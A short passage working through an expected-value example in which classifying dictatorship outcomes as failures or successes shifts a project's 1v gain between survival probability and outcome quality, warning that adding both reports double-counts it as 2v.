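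If dictatorships count as failures, p rises from 72% to 73% while Vs stays at 100v, a gain of 1v. If they count as successes, p stays at 80% while Vs rises from 90v to 91.25v, also a gain of 1v. But if one team reports the gain in survival, another reports the gain in quality, and a funder adds the two, the project will seem to be worth 2v.
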